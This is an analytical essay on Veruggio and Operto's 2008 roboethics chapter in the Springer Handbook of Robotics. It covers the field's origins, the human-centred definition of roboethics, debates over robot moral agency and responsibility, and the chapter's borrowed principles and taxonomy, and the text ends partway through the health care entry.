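# Veruggio and Operto's 2008 handbook chapter on roboethics

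## Where the chapter came from and what it contains

Gianmarco Veruggio and Fiorella Operto, who both worked in Genoa, wrote "Roboethics: Social and Ethical Implications of Robotics" for the *Springer Handbook of Robotics*, a large reference work for engineers published in 2008. The chapter presents roboethics as an applied ethics for the people who design, make and use robots. Applied ethics is the branch of ethics that applies moral principles to a particular practice, such as medicine or engineering. The chapter closes with a taxonomy of ethical problems arranged by field of robotics. Much of the material comes from a 2004 symposium and the EURON Roboethics Roadmap, a collective study from 2006. The Handbook's second edition, published in 2016, has a revised version of the chapter with George Bekey as a third author.

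### The Handbook and the two authors

Bruno Siciliano, a professor of control and robotics at the University of Naples, and Oussama Khatib, a professor of computer science at Stanford, edited the Handbook. In their preface to the *Springer Handbook of Robotics*, Siciliano and Khatib (2008) date the start of the project to May 2002 and count 64 chapters, 165 authors and more than 1,650 pages. Most other descriptions give about 1,600 pages. The difference depends on whether the 60 or so pages of front matter, numbered in Roman numerals, are added to the 1,611 pages that follow. On its page for the book, Springer recommends it to robotics experts and to newcomers such as engineers, medical doctors, computer scientists and designers.

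On 5 February 2009 the Association of American Publishers gave the handbook two of its PROSE Awards for professional and scholarly books, one for engineering and technology and a broader one for physical sciences and mathematics. Fondazione Bassetti's *Springer Handbook of Robotics* (2009), a notice by an Italian foundation that had been following roboethics for some years, reported the awards and highlighted Veruggio and Operto's chapter. The awards went to the whole book, so they are weak evidence about the quality of any one chapter.

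Each chapter of the handbook had at least three reviewers, typically the editor of that part of the book and two people who had written related chapters. Outside experts took part only in some cases. Siciliano and Khatib do not name the reviewers of individual chapters, but if the roboethics chapter went through the usual procedure, its reviewers were mostly roboticists and may not have included a philosopher or a lawyer.

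Veruggio was an engineer in Genoa at the Italian National Research Council's institute for electronics, information engineering and telecommunications. Operto worked at the School of Robotics (Scuola di Robotica), also in Genoa, and Veruggio also wrote under the School's name. The School matters more here than the Research Council because it organised the 2004 symposium and coordinated the project behind the Roadmap.

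### From "technoethics" to the Roadmap

Roboethics developed directly from "technoethics". In a talk to fellow roboticists, *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) credited the idea to a collaboration between José María Galván, a professor of theology at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, and Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. Galván gave a seminar in Pisa in March 2001 on theological questions about humans and technology, and that November he spoke on technoethics at a conference on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. He returned to the subject at the main international robotics conference in 2002, and a robotics magazine printed that contribution in December 2003. Galván held that technology is one of the things that set human beings apart from animals, rather than a mere addition to human beings, so a robot has an ethical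 dimension from the start.

Sources disagree about when the word "roboethics" first appeared. Later accounts often say that Veruggio coined it in 2002. The chapter's abstract, which the National Research Council also keeps on file under Veruggio (2008), *Roboethics*, gives "2001/2002" for the first proposal and 2004 for the first public discussion. Yet Veruggio (2006), in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, wrote that people first "officially" used the word at the 2004 symposium. Veruggio said in a later interview, Veruggio and Operto (2010), *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, that the word did not exist before the symposium, not even on Google.

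Most of this is consistent if Veruggio had the word by about 2002 and launched it publicly in 2004. The "2001" in the abstract probably refers to the idea rather than the word, since the sentence is about the new applied ethics and Galván gave his first talks in 2001 and 2002. The chapter's reference list supports this reading, because it places Galván's March 2001 seminar right next to a hearing that Veruggio gave to an Italian Senate committee in 2002. Taken literally, the interview rules out 2002, but Veruggio said in it that he "had called" the field roboethics, which leaves room for an earlier date. Still, no title from before 2004 in the chapter's reference list contains the word, so the evidence for the 2002 coinage seems to be largely Veruggio's own account. The public launch in 2004 is much better documented.

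That launch was the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held over two days in Sanremo at the end of January 2004. The School of Robotics organised it together with Dario's laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. The setting was Villa Nobel, the house where Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, spent his last years and wrote the will that founded the prizes. Roboticists met philosophers, jurists, sociologists, anthropologists and moralists there. One of the anthropologists, Daniela Cerqui, sorted the roboticists' attitudes into three:

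- Some had no interest in ethics, because they regarded their work as strictly technical.
- Some cared about short-term questions, such as whether a robot respects social conventions or helps elderly people well.
- Some worried about long-term and global questions, such as the gap between rich countries that build robots and poor ones that do not.

An engineering handbook needed a chapter on ethics in large part because some people fell into Cerqui's first camp.

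Also in 2004, the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) set up a technical committee on roboethics to give the society a framework for dealing with the ethical implications of robotics research. Its members were Dario, Ronald Arkin and Kazuo Tanie. The committee organised a workshop at the society's conference in Barcelona in April 2005, where Veruggio gave the talk on the birth of roboethics.

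In Barcelona, Veruggio also announced that EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, had agreed to fund an "atelier", a research workshop that would draw up a roadmap for the field. He hoped it would produce, among other things, a "Rosetta Stone" of ethical guidelines adjusted to different cultures, religions and faiths. He expected the atelier to meet in Rome in October 2005, but it met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The organisers chose participants for their part in earlier meetings, their cross-cultural attitude and their interest in applied ethics. They asked each participant for one major contribution in their own field and a few more on subjects outside it.

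The result was the Roadmap, to which Veruggio said more than 50 scientists and technologists had contributed. He described it as a preliminary taxonomy of sensitive problems, open to correction, and not a declaration of principles, since nobody had authorised the group to draw one up. Little of the Rosetta Stone seems to have survived in the Roadmap, whose section on intercultural dialogue is a list of ten organisations and meetings.

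Some authors date the Roadmap to 2006 and others to 2007. Release 1.1, from July 2006, is marked as having restricted circulation and invites further development. Veruggio presented the Roadmap at a humanoid robotics conference in Genoa in December 2006, and the chapter cites that version. A citation dated 2007 most likely refers to a later release, not a separate study.

### An ethics ahead of the scandal

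Roboticists wanted an ethics, though nobody was forcing one on them, because of what had happened in other sciences. In Barcelona, Veruggio said that nuclear physics and genetic engineering had faced the ethical consequences of their research only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", after which a shocked public called for the applications to be halted or strictly controlled. By July 2006, the Roadmap's list was nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science. The argument was that robotics could be next, and that roboticists would do better to work out their principles beforehand than "only under the pressure of grievous events".

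Veruggio and Operto were open about wanting both to prevent harm and to protect robotics. In the 2010 interview Veruggio complained that the public knows robots mainly from films, and worried that the resulting misconceptions could lead societies to obstruct advanced research. He concluded that the robotics community should be "the author of its own destiny", working with philosophers and lawyers but not leaving the moral questions to them. The Roadmap has a similar balance, endorsing precaution and then quoting the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini to the effect that precaution should not paralyse science.

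The comparison gives decent support to the claim that a late reckoning harms a science. Physics is the clearest case, and the Roadmap refers to Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the point at which concern about the uses of science grew. Computer science is a weaker example because the passage that adds it to the list names no event in computing. A bigger gap is that the argument also needs early ethical reflection to have been able to prevent the harm or the backlash, and a list of fields that reflected late cannot show this. The comparison also understates the harm robotics had already done. The authors hoped to get ahead of a public reckoning, but Veruggio acknowledged in 2005 that "intelligent" weapons were already killing people.

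### What is in the chapter

The Handbook's table of contents lists the chapter as number 64, on pages 1499 to 1524. It is the last chapter in the book, in the part on human-centred and life-like robotics. Its DOI, a publisher's permanent identifier for a text, ends in 65, which has led to some confusion. Springer's online listing includes the editors' unnumbered introduction as the first of 65 chapters, so the DOIs almost certainly run one ahead of the printed chapter numbers, and 64 is correct.

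Springer sells the full text. This account takes the chapter's headings and page numbers from the Handbook's table of contents, and its aims from the abstract. For the content of the sections, it relies on the chapter's reference list and two similar texts from 2006: the Roadmap and an article in a journal of information ethics, Veruggio and Operto (2006), *Roboethics*.

| Section | First page | Subject, paraphrased from the heading | Roadmap section with the same heading |
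|---|---|---|---|
| 64.1 | 1501 | Remarks on method | |
| 64.2 | 1502 | What sets robotics apart | 6.1 |
| 64.3 | 1502 | What counts as a robot | 6.3 |
| 64.4 | 1503 | How readily different cultures accept robots | |
| 64.5 | 1503 | Robots in literature and in current debate | |
| 64.6 | 1504 | The new applied ethics itself | |
| 64.7 | 1505 | How ethics relates to morality | |
| 64.8 | 1505 | Theories of morality | |
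| 64.9 | 1506 | Ethics for scientists and engineers | 3 |
| 64.10 | 1507 | What rules need if they are to work | 3.11 |
| 64.11 | 1507 | Putting principles into operation | 3.12 |
| 64.12 | 1507 | Ethical problems of an information society | 2.3 |
| 64.13 | 1509 | Bringing different principles into line | |
| 64.14 | 1510 | The responsibility of professionals | |
| 64.15 | 1511 | The taxonomy of problems | 7 |
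| 64.16 | 1519 | Conclusions and suggested reading | |

Seven of the sixteen headings are the same as in the Roadmap. In the abstract, Veruggio and Operto credit the Roadmap only as the basis of the taxonomy, but the chapter seems to take more from it, including a good part of the general discussion of ethics.

The order suits the audience. According to the abstract, some of the issues are well known to engineers but not to scholars of the humanities, and others are the reverse, so Veruggio and Operto go over the basic concepts for both groups. Sections 64.2 to 64.6, about three pages, are mostly about robots. In the 2006 article, Veruggio and Operto described robotics as a mixture of mechanics, computer science, artificial intelligence and several other disciplines, and as humanity's first attempt to replicate an intelligent and autonomous entity. They warned that words such as "autonomy"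 and "learning" mean different things for a human, an animal and a machine.

Under the heading "What is a Robot?" they listed four views without choosing between them. Robots may be nothing but machines. They may have an ethical dimension as products of human culture, as Galván held. They may be moral agents in the limited sense that they can do good or evil without having minds, as the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued. Or they may be a new species that will surpass humans morally as well as intellectually, as the writer J. Storrs Hall expected.

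The article also has a short passage on culture, which is probably the basis for sections 64.4 and 64.5. European literature is full of automata that rebel against their makers, while Japanese mythology, according to the authors, has no such theme and treats machines as friendly. The reference list includes the literary writers Karel Čapek, whose play introduced the word "robot", and Isaac Asimov. It also includes a contribution to the debate of the time, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an alarmed essay published in 2000 by the computer scientist Bill Joy.

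About six pages on ethics follow, which are probably most useful to engineers. The corresponding section of the Roadmap distinguishes morality, the standards of right and wrong, from ethics, the study of those standards. It then summarises the main moral theories: utilitarianism, contractualism, duty-based ethics and the older virtue ethics. Next it lists ten kinds of instrument for putting principles into practice, ranging from an oath for scientists through codes and conventions to law. Its conditions for making them work are fairly mundane, such as transparent procedures, periodic review and help from ethics committees. Section 64.12 introduces computer ethics, already an established field, and the reference list includes its founders, among them Norbert Wiener, Joseph Weizenbaum and James Moor.

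The taxonomy, by far the longest section, takes up the next eight pages, nearly a third of the chapter. According to the abstract, it came out of three years of discussion among roboticists and humanities scholars, which would have begun around the time of the Sanremo symposium. The conclusions and 70 references fill the remaining pages. Several references are later than the Roadmap, including an April 2007 presentation on a planned Korean charter of robot ethics and David Levy's book *Love and Sex with Robots*, from the same year. Veruggio and Operto were evidently still adding material in 2007, when most of the Handbook's chapters reached their final form.

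## Roboethics as the ethics of people who design, make and use robots

### The definition

Veruggio and Operto call roboethics a new applied ethics in the chapter's abstract, but they define it more exactly in other texts. In their 2006 article, they described it as the applied ethics "that should inspire the design, manufacturing and use of robots". In a 2010 interview with both of them, Veruggio defined it at more length as "an applied ethics whose objective is to develop scientific – cultural – technical tools" that different social groups and beliefs can share. These tools are meant to encourage robotics "for the advancement of human society and individuals" and to help prevent its misuse against humankind. The chapter's own wording is probably close to one of these definitions.

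The 2006 version specifies whose conduct is at issue, and the 2010 version adds a purpose that includes encouraging robotics. This is a little odd for a branch of ethics. A bioethicist can conclude that medicine would be better off without some technique and still be doing bioethics. Veruggio's definition allows a similar verdict on robots only if the whole technique counts as a misuse.

For Veruggio, roboethics is "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", not the "Ethics of Robots", an "ethical chip" in the hardware or ethical behaviour in the software. This separates it from machine ethics, the study of how a machine could itself follow moral rules or make moral decisions. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor calls such a machine an explicit ethical agent, one that can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations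 and work out what to do.

*What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) gives the example of a hospital robot that dispenses drugs, some of which run low in an epidemic. How the robot should rank the patients is a problem in machine ethics, while whether the hospital should leave the ranking to a robot at all, and who is responsible for the result, are problems in roboethics. The two fields overlap because the programmer who writes the ranking is also designing a robot.

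The distinction between roboethics and machine ethics was less clear at first. In the Roadmap of July 2006, Veruggio wrote that the subject was human ethics, not the robot's "artificial ethics". Yet a later section leaves open whether roboethics is the ethics of robots or of robotic scientists, and mentions a need to "implement Roboethics in robots", which is machine ethics. Veruggio and Operto removed both passages before publishing the article that December.

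### Three senses of "robot ethics"

In a 2012 essay, Veruggio and the philosopher Keith Abney acknowledged that "robot ethics" is ambiguous and separated three senses:

- An applied ethics, similar to bioethics, that deals with the effects of robots on society. It covers human dignity and integrity, the rights of the weakest, and a "robotics divide" that could worsen old inequalities or create new ones.
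- The moral code that programmers put into a robot. People can judge by this code that a robot acted morally or immorally, and the cause of an immoral act may be a mechanical fault, a bug or a lack of foresight. The robot is unaware of the code and is "just following orders".
- The ability of a robot to reason about ethics self-consciously and choose freely what to do. Such a robot would be a full moral agent, and it would be responsible for its actions in place of its designers.

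The chapter uses "roboethics" only for the first level. A year earlier, Veruggio, Jorge Solis and Machiel Van der Loos had made almost the same division in an editorial for a robotics magazine. They wrote that roboethics produces the guidelines on what is ethically acceptable, and machine ethics deals with building those guidelines into robots. They considered the third level speculative. The vocabulary was still unsettled, though. In the 2010 interview, Veruggio had used "Robot-Ethics" for something narrower, the study of technical safety and security procedures.

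Humans' duties to robots do not fit neatly into any of the three meanings. Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos place them under the third, because they think it makes sense to talk about robots' rights only once a robot has a conscience and chooses freely. Asaro also distinguishes three things that "ethics in robotics" might mean, but he counts how people treat robots as one of them. The other two are the ethics of people who design and use robots and the ethical systems inside robots.

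Asaro's division seems better on this point. People can owe something to a being that is not a moral agent, as most think they do to infants and animals, and Veruggio put animal welfare on the Roadmap's list of ethical issues. If users had duties towards robots, an ethics for people who design, make and use robots would have to include those duties, so the definition does not rule the topic out. Veruggio set it aside as a matter of priority, saying in the interview that we have to secure human rights for everyone on earth before discussing the rights of robots. Taken strictly, that view would postpone animal welfare too.

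### Why people come first

Veruggio gave the argument for a human-centred ethics in the Roadmap, and the December article has it in nearly the same words. It goes roughly like this:

1. The study looks about ten years ahead, at developments one can reasonably infer from the current state of robotics.
2. Within that span, robot consciousness, free will, sense of dignity and emotions are premature topics.
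3. Some human problems are already urgent: the use of military robots against populations that have none, terrorism, and robotic implants and augmentation.
4. So the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots comes first.

The first premise limits the scope to ten years. EURON's technical research roadmap, the wider project to which the ethics study belonged, looked 20 years ahead, so the ethicists gave themselves half the time. A shorter horizon makes forecasts safer, and the argument depends heavily on it, because most of what Veruggio leaves out lies further ahead. The ten years from the Roadmap ended in 2016, the year of the Handbook's second edition, so anyone who wants to use the argument today needs to defend the second premise again for the next decade.

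The second premise held up as a forecast, since no robot of 2016 was a serious candidate for consciousness. Veruggio also had a more philosophical reason for it. In the interview he attacked the "Pinocchio principle", his name for the idea that reproducing human functions more and more perfectly amounts to producing a human being. In his view, a robot that displays an emotion is using emotional language to interact with people, and only the people feel anything. He proposed marking the properties of robots with a star, so that a robot would have intelligence* rather than intelligence. The star was meant to keep people from concluding that robots are the same as humans because they share some features.

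The star is a useful warning against assuming that two things share a nature because we use the same word for both. But it cannot show that robots lack the property, because a critic would dispute that intelligence* differs from intelligence in a way that matters morally.

The third premise is the most convincing. These were real problems in 2006, and nobody needed a theory of robot minds to see them. But they are also partly about the machines. A robot soldier in a city has to tell civilians from fighters, and Asaro pointed out that rules of engagement that are enough for human soldiers may not be enough for robots, which lack the background knowledge and the developed moral sense. Deciding what to build into the machine is therefore part of the urgent problem. The Roadmap even lists unemotional behaviour that is "potentially more ethical than humans" among the benefits of military robots,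 which is a claim about how machines would act.

Even if we grant all three premises, the argument from urgency shows only that human ethics should come first. Veruggio was careful about this in the Roadmap, where he wrote that, for this first release, the group had "chosen" to examine the people involved. By 2010 he was saying that roboethics simply is human ethics. He was entitled to define his word that way, but the argument doesn't support that definition.

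Veruggio also called it "absolutely clear" that without a "deep rooting of Roboethics in society", the premises for implementing an artificial ethics in robots' control systems will be missing. He did not argue for this in the Roadmap. The 2011 editorial has the beginnings of an argument, which is that someone has to work out what is acceptable before anyone can program it. Asaro's example of a dispensing robot shows why that matters. If engineers build a hospital's existing policy on scarce drugs into the robot, they enforce the morality of that policy, and patients can reasonably ask whose policy it was and whether it was fair.

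This is good support for a modest version of the claim, that the public should agree on the rules before engineers write the code. The version that calls for deep roots in society is harder to defend. Asaro argued that engineers can design a self-driving car to obey traffic law without choosing a particular ethical theory. Societies did have to settle their traffic laws first, but they did so without roboethics. Asaro also expected legal requirements to be the first thing to compel engineers to build ethical robots, whether or not the profession has absorbed its own ethics.

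### What the definition assumes about robots and roboticists

Veruggio and Operto did not choose among the four views of what a robot is, but some of the views fit their definition of roboethics better than others.

On the first view, robots are only machines and will never have consciousness, free will or more autonomy than their designers gave them. Veruggio and Operto note that roboethics is then comparable to an applied ethics for engineering. The definition requires no more than this view, because people make and use robots and are therefore responsible for them. But the view makes roboethics look less new than its founders believed. It also fits badly with the Roadmap's claim that a robot that learns from experience can behave in ways its designers cannot predict.

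The definition is compatible with Galván's view that an ethical dimension is intrinsic to robots, but does not depend on it. Galván saw humanoid robots as symbolic devices that people use to extend their own powers and act with charity. A roboticist who believes this has an extra reason to care about design, in addition to the ordinary reasons that apply to every roboticist.

Floridi's view that robots can be moral agents without having minds is compatible with the definition, because it adds a second kind of moral agent without removing the first. Hall's view conflicts with it. If robots become a new species with consciences and an "unshaken morality", an ethics for humans alone would leave out the better moral agents. The chapter leaves this possibility out only because of its ten-year horizon.

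The definition therefore needs a weak form of the first view, that for now robots cannot be held responsible for what they do. In the 2011 editorial, Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos went further. They called robots tools that are unaware of their human creators' choices, and concluded that the creators are morally responsible for what robots do, good or bad.

The definition also assumes that roboticists will accept this responsibility, but Daniela Cerqui's three attitudes suggest that some would not. Roboticists with no interest in ethics denied having any social or moral responsibility in their work, so they would reject the definition. Those with short-term concerns already accepted the responsibility in practice. Those with long-term concerns also asked whether rich countries should develop robotics differently so that poor countries would benefit more.

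Cerqui's long-term group also worried about people. As Veruggio reports them, none of the three attitudes involves robot minds or robot rights. This is some evidence that a human-centred ethics matched what the profession cared about, though not strong, because Veruggio gives no numbers for the groups.

### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and J. W. Sanders dispute the inference that only human ethics matters because robots are not conscious. Veruggio and Operto summarize their view as follows. Artificial agents can be moral patients, which others can act upon for good or evil, and they can also be moral agents, because moral agency does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi calls this "mind-less morality". With this approach, one can study the morality of what a machine does without first settling whether it has feelings.

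If this is right, the second premise of the human-centred argument is irrelevant, because some robots might be moral agents today even if consciousness is a century away. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing moral agents from persons. His requirements include significant autonomy from programmers and operators, and behaviour that one can explain only by ascribing to the robot some "intention" to do good or harm.

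Veruggio has a fairly good reply, although it is not the one in the Roadmap. Floridi and Sanders, on this summary, separate agency from responsibility, so a defender of human-centred ethics can agree that a robot did something evil and still ask which person is responsible. Veruggio said in the interview, while discussing weapons, that only human beings, who can reason and have free will, bear moral responsibility. That principle would be the real basis for putting people first, and it does not depend on a ten-year forecast. However, it gives no reason to leave the conduct of robots out of ethics. The objection therefore works against a *purely* human ethics but does not refute the claim about responsibility.

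### Asaro's whole system of people and machines

In an article printed directly after Veruggio and Operto's in the same journal issue, Asaro objects that looking only at individual humans, or only at individual robots, misses how they act together. He calls robots socio-technical systems and argues that an ethics of robots has to consider "the whole assembly" of humans and machines. He borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who corrected the slogan that guns do not kill people, people do, by saying that people with guns kill people.

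Asaro also rejects a sharp line between amoral machines and moral agents. He describes a series of steps:

1. Robots with moral significance make choices that matter morally, even if they make them no more thoughtfully than a pair of dice.
2. Robots with moral intelligence have some ethical reasoning built in.
3. Robots with dynamic moral intelligence learn new ethical lessons or develop their own ethical systems.
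4. Full moral agents might also need consciousness, self-awareness or the ability to feel pain, and would have both rights and responsibilities.

Children already fall in the middle, since societies hold them partly responsible. Asaro would start from the law for practical purposes. Courts have long experience dividing responsibility within complicated organisations, and they can hold a corporation liable without deciding whether it has a mind.

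Asaro's unit of analysis improves on an ethics that treats designers, makers and users separately. A hospital's purchasing rules, a manufacturer's deadlines and a nurse's habits can combine to cause a harm that no one person's ethics would have prevented. Asaro also warned against assigning moral agency to robots too early, because people could then avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. Veruggio had a related worry in the interview, that operators who feel they share responsibility with a robot may disengage from the ethics of their actions. The two disagree mainly over the unit of analysis, and Veruggio could adopt Asaro's while still holding that responsibility ultimately rests with people.

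### A care robot that learns after delivery

A hypothetical case challenges that idea further. A clinic buys a robot that helps patients out of bed. After delivery the robot continues to learn, adjusting its grip and speed to get each patient upright with as few interruptions as possible. One patient tends to pause halfway, and the robot learns that a faster lift avoids the pause. The faster lift later dislocates the patient's weak shoulder. No designer programmed or foresaw this movement, and the staff had followed the manual.

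The robot caused the injury, and on Floridi's account it may have done something evil, but it cannot sincerely apologise or pay damages. The 2011 editorial concludes that robots' creators are responsible because robots are unaware tools. This conclusion needs more support, since a storm is not responsible for the damage it does either, and it does not follow that somebody else is. Anyone defending the human-centred view needs to explain why the robot is different.

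The obvious difference is that people decided to put it there. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, call this "operational morality". They link a robot's actions and inactions to the decisions, assumptions, analyses and investments of the people who invent, make, commission, deploy and handle it. In the clinic, someone decided to leave the learning switched on around patients, someone assumed that fewer interruptions meant better help, and presumably someone decided how much to spend on testing the robot with frail people.

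Nobody foresaw this particular lift, but this kind of failure was foreseeable, since Veruggio had warned in 2006 that learning can make a robot unpredictable to its own designers. A designer who knows this and sets no limit on the lifting speed has made a mistake that one can describe without mentioning the particular injury. Asaro similarly held that the designer of a learning method remains responsible for its effectiveness. He allowed that designers might someday stop being responsible for a robot, as parents do once a child has grown up, but a robot that has learned only to lift people faster is nowhere near that point.

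Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the reply in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, which came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They consider it generally clear that responsible robotics is about human responsibility, not about attributing responsibility to machines. By accountability they mean being able to trace decisions, actions and changes to specific actors, from the design of a robot through its software updates to its operation and maintenance. They want designers to define emerging behaviour in advance and avoid it if it implies risks. Read strictly, this would have prohibited the clinic's robot from experimenting with lifting speeds on patients, which would have prevented the shoulder injury but also removed some of the benefit of a robot that adapts.

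Everyone may still have been careful. The manufacturer might have tested the robot thoroughly and set a sensible speed limit, and the patient's shoulder might have been weaker than anyone knew. This case fits the culpability gap, where a harm occurs and nobody deserves the blame. It is one of four responsibility gaps that Araiza-Illan and colleagues take from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. Human-centred ethics does not close this gap, and neither would blaming the robot, which would also do nothing for the patient. The manufacturer and the clinic can still owe compensation, an explanation and a change to the robot, because they chose to expose a patient to a machine whose behaviour they could not fully predict. Liability law can often secure the compensation without settling what kind of agent the robot is.

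So in this case the human-centred position deals reasonably well with who must act afterwards, but less well with who is to blame. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list the relation between a robot's agency and causal, legal and moral responsibility among the gaps that philosophers, engineers and regulators have yet to fill. The case also shows a problem with Veruggio's 2010 definition, which aims to prevent the "misuse" of robotics. "Harm" would have been the better word, because nobody in the clinic misused anything.

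## The chapter's principles and its taxonomy of problems

### Principles from other fields

Veruggio and Operto did not write new moral principles for robotics. They borrowed from bioethics, computer ethics, engineering and environmental policy.

The longest borrowing is a list of thirteen principles "to be followed in Roboethics", which Veruggio printed in the Roadmap without commentary. Five protect the individual: dignity and human rights, personal autonomy and responsibility, informed consent, privacy, and confidentiality. Five more concern fairness between people and groups: equality and justice, freedom from discrimination and stigma, respect for different cultures, solidarity, and benefits shared by everyone. The other three are "benefit and harm", social responsibility, and responsibility for the biosphere.

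Nearly all of these closely match article headings in the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which UNESCO adopted in October 2005. The Roadmap refers to the declaration, but not as the source of the list. A few of UNESCO's principles are missing, including those on human vulnerability and on people who are unable to consent. These two omissions are odd because the Roadmap goes on to discuss robots that babysit children and look after the elderly.

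Nothing on the list is specific to robots, and some items, such as "benefit and harm", are topics rather than rules. It is unclear whether the chapter includes the list. The chapter cites Veruggio's December 2006 conference paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, which leaves out the thirteen principles. But the principles reappear in *The Roboethics Roadmap*, the slides Veruggio and Operto showed at a workshop in Rome in April 2007, when they were still adding to the chapter.

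The chapter almost certainly does include PAPA, a set of four issues from computer ethics, since the acronym is in its list of abbreviations. Veruggio and Operto call PAPA a code of ethics, but it consists of questions:

- Privacy: what must people reveal about themselves, and with what safeguards?
- Accuracy: who answers for errors in information, and how does the injured party get compensation?
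- Property: who owns information and the channels that carry it, and what is a fair price?
- Access: what information does a person or an organisation have a right to obtain?

The PAPA categories carry over well to a household robot that maps the rooms and recognises the family. For example, someone has to decide whether the manufacturer may keep the map. The categories work less well for physical harm, such as when a robot misjudges where a person is standing and breaks their arm.

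Engineers' professional codes fill that gap. The Roadmap quotes five duties from the American Council of Engineering Companies: hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount", work only within one's competence, make only truthful public statements, serve each client faithfully and avoid improper ways of winning work. This is the only one of the borrowed sets that ranks its duties. If a client wants to skip a safety test, the engineer knows that the public comes before the client. The chapter seems to expand on this material, with a section on professional responsibility and an abbreviation, RCR for "responsible conduct of research", that the Roadmap lacks.

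Veruggio also advises professionals who work with sensitive technologies to follow the precautionary principle, as worded in the Wingspread Statement of January 1998. Under this principle, people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. This suits learning robots fairly well, since nobody can predict everything they will do. But the principle covers only when to take precautions, not which ones to take or how much they may cost.

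Veruggio then derives further rules from the precautionary principle: not treating people as instruments, non-discrimination, informed consent and equity, a sense of reciprocity, and data protection. These rules don't follow from that principle. A robot that serves some customers worse because of their ethnicity wrongs them even if there is no scientific uncertainty and no threat to health or the environment. The rules are sensible, but they need some other basis, and most overlap with the thirteen principles.

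### The eight fields

Veruggio took the taxonomy's fields, "with few modifications", from EURON's research roadmap, and tried to analyse the current situation in each field rather than what one might imagine. Each entry describes the technology and then lists benefits, problems and recommendations, mostly in short phrases. The Roadmap's version of July 2006 looks like this:

| Field | Main problems | Recommendations |
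|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behaviour; unreliable judgement by the robot; safety and security; lost jobs; emotional attachment; use as a tool to control people | Five technical safeguards |
| Industrial production | Lost jobs; technical dependability | Welfare policies and education in new skills |
| Service robots and smart homes | Unpredictable behaviour from learning; privacy, safety and security; liability; addiction; psychological problems | Updated standards; privacy law; monitoring the mental health of lonely users |
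| Networked robots | Unpredictable team behaviour; reliance of basic services on complex systems; liability; hacking; privacy | Updated fault-tolerance standards |
| Outdoor robots | Overexploitation of the planet; threats to other forms of life; addiction; dual use | Research on and monitoring of environmental effects |
| Health care | Cost; dependability; fatal breakdowns; reduced dexterity and sensory input for surgeons | A joint committee with bioethicists; high security and reliability |
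| Military | Unpredictable behaviour from learning; failure in complex hostile settings; liability; telling humans from robots; strain on augmented soldiers | Public debate; awareness among researchers; groups to work on compliance with international rules |
| Education and entertainment | Children's confusion of real and imaginary; addiction; attachment to sexual robots; safety; misinformation | Monitoring by schools, psychologists and consumer organisations |

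Dual use, listed under outdoor robots, means the possibility of turning a technology made for civilian purposes to military or harmful ones.

The chapter probably keeps these eight fields. The slides that Veruggio and Operto showed in April 2007 have the same eight in the same order. The chapter's reference list is further evidence, since it seems to follow the order of citation rather than the alphabet. Towards the end, its topics go from sociable robots to biorobotics, rehabilitation, warfare and then Levy's book on love and sex with robots, which is roughly the order of the Roadmap's entries.

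The wording of individual problems may well have changed, but the clearest difference is in how the two texts present the taxonomy. Veruggio called it "preliminary and non exhaustive" in the Roadmap, while the chapter's abstract calls it a "detailed taxonomy" of the most significant ethical, legal and societal issues. According to the abstract, three years of discussion went into the taxonomy, whereas the Roadmap describes a one-year survey of the field.

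### Humanoids and the five safeguards

The humanoids entry is the most developed one. Robots of this kind have a body that resembles a human one, and Veruggio expected them to work mainly where interaction with people matters most, such as in health care, babysitting, museums and offices. He proposed that standards committees set up working groups on international rules for commercial robots, covering five safeguards:

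- *Safety.* Operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly.
- *Security.* Hardware and software keys should prevent inappropriate or illegal use.
- *Traceability.* A recorder like an aircraft's black box should document what the robot does.
- *Identifiability.* Robots should have identification and serial numbers, as cars do.
- *Privacy.* Encryption and passwords should protect sensitive data that the robot needs or collects.

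These are good proposals, and more concrete than anything else in the taxonomy. An engineer can build a black box but would find it hard to know how to build solidarity and cooperation. The proposals would also have helped with the clinic's lifting robot, because a recording could show when the faster lift began and who could have noticed.

The operator limit is hard to apply to a robot that learns, because nobody can fully guarantee that it will behave correctly. The condition for limiting its autonomy would therefore always hold. A usable rule needs a threshold, such as a maximum force or speed near people, and the entry doesn't give one.

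Two of the safeguards also conflict. A black box in a home robot records the people in the home, and a more complete recording makes it easier to settle who was at fault but reduces privacy. Encryption keeps outsiders away from the recording, but the family may object to the manufacturer having it. The Roadmap's general list of ethical issues includes "Privacy vs. traceability of actions", so the group knew about the conflict, but the humanoids entry recommends both safeguards without mentioning it.

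The safeguards match the technical half of the entry's problems. The other half consists of job losses to robots, psychological problems such as attachment, panic or a feeling of subordination, and the risk that humanoids become an "extraordinary tool" for controlling human beings. Security keys do not prevent such control by a robot's lawful owner. For these problems, Veruggio recommends only that engineers keep up with the longer-term effects of robotics and that roboticists adopt the spirit of the Fukuoka World Robot Declaration, a 2004 Japanese statement expressing the hope that robots will be partners to humans, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society.

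### Health care without consent or privacy

The health care entry covers surgical robots, artificial limbs, organs and senses, robots that care for patients and for elderly or disabled people, and tiny robots for biology and medicine. Among the benefits are faster recovery from surgery, greater precision and more independent lives. Veruggio lists five problems:

- the expense of the systems
- dependability
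- reduced dexterity, workspace and sensory input for the surgeon
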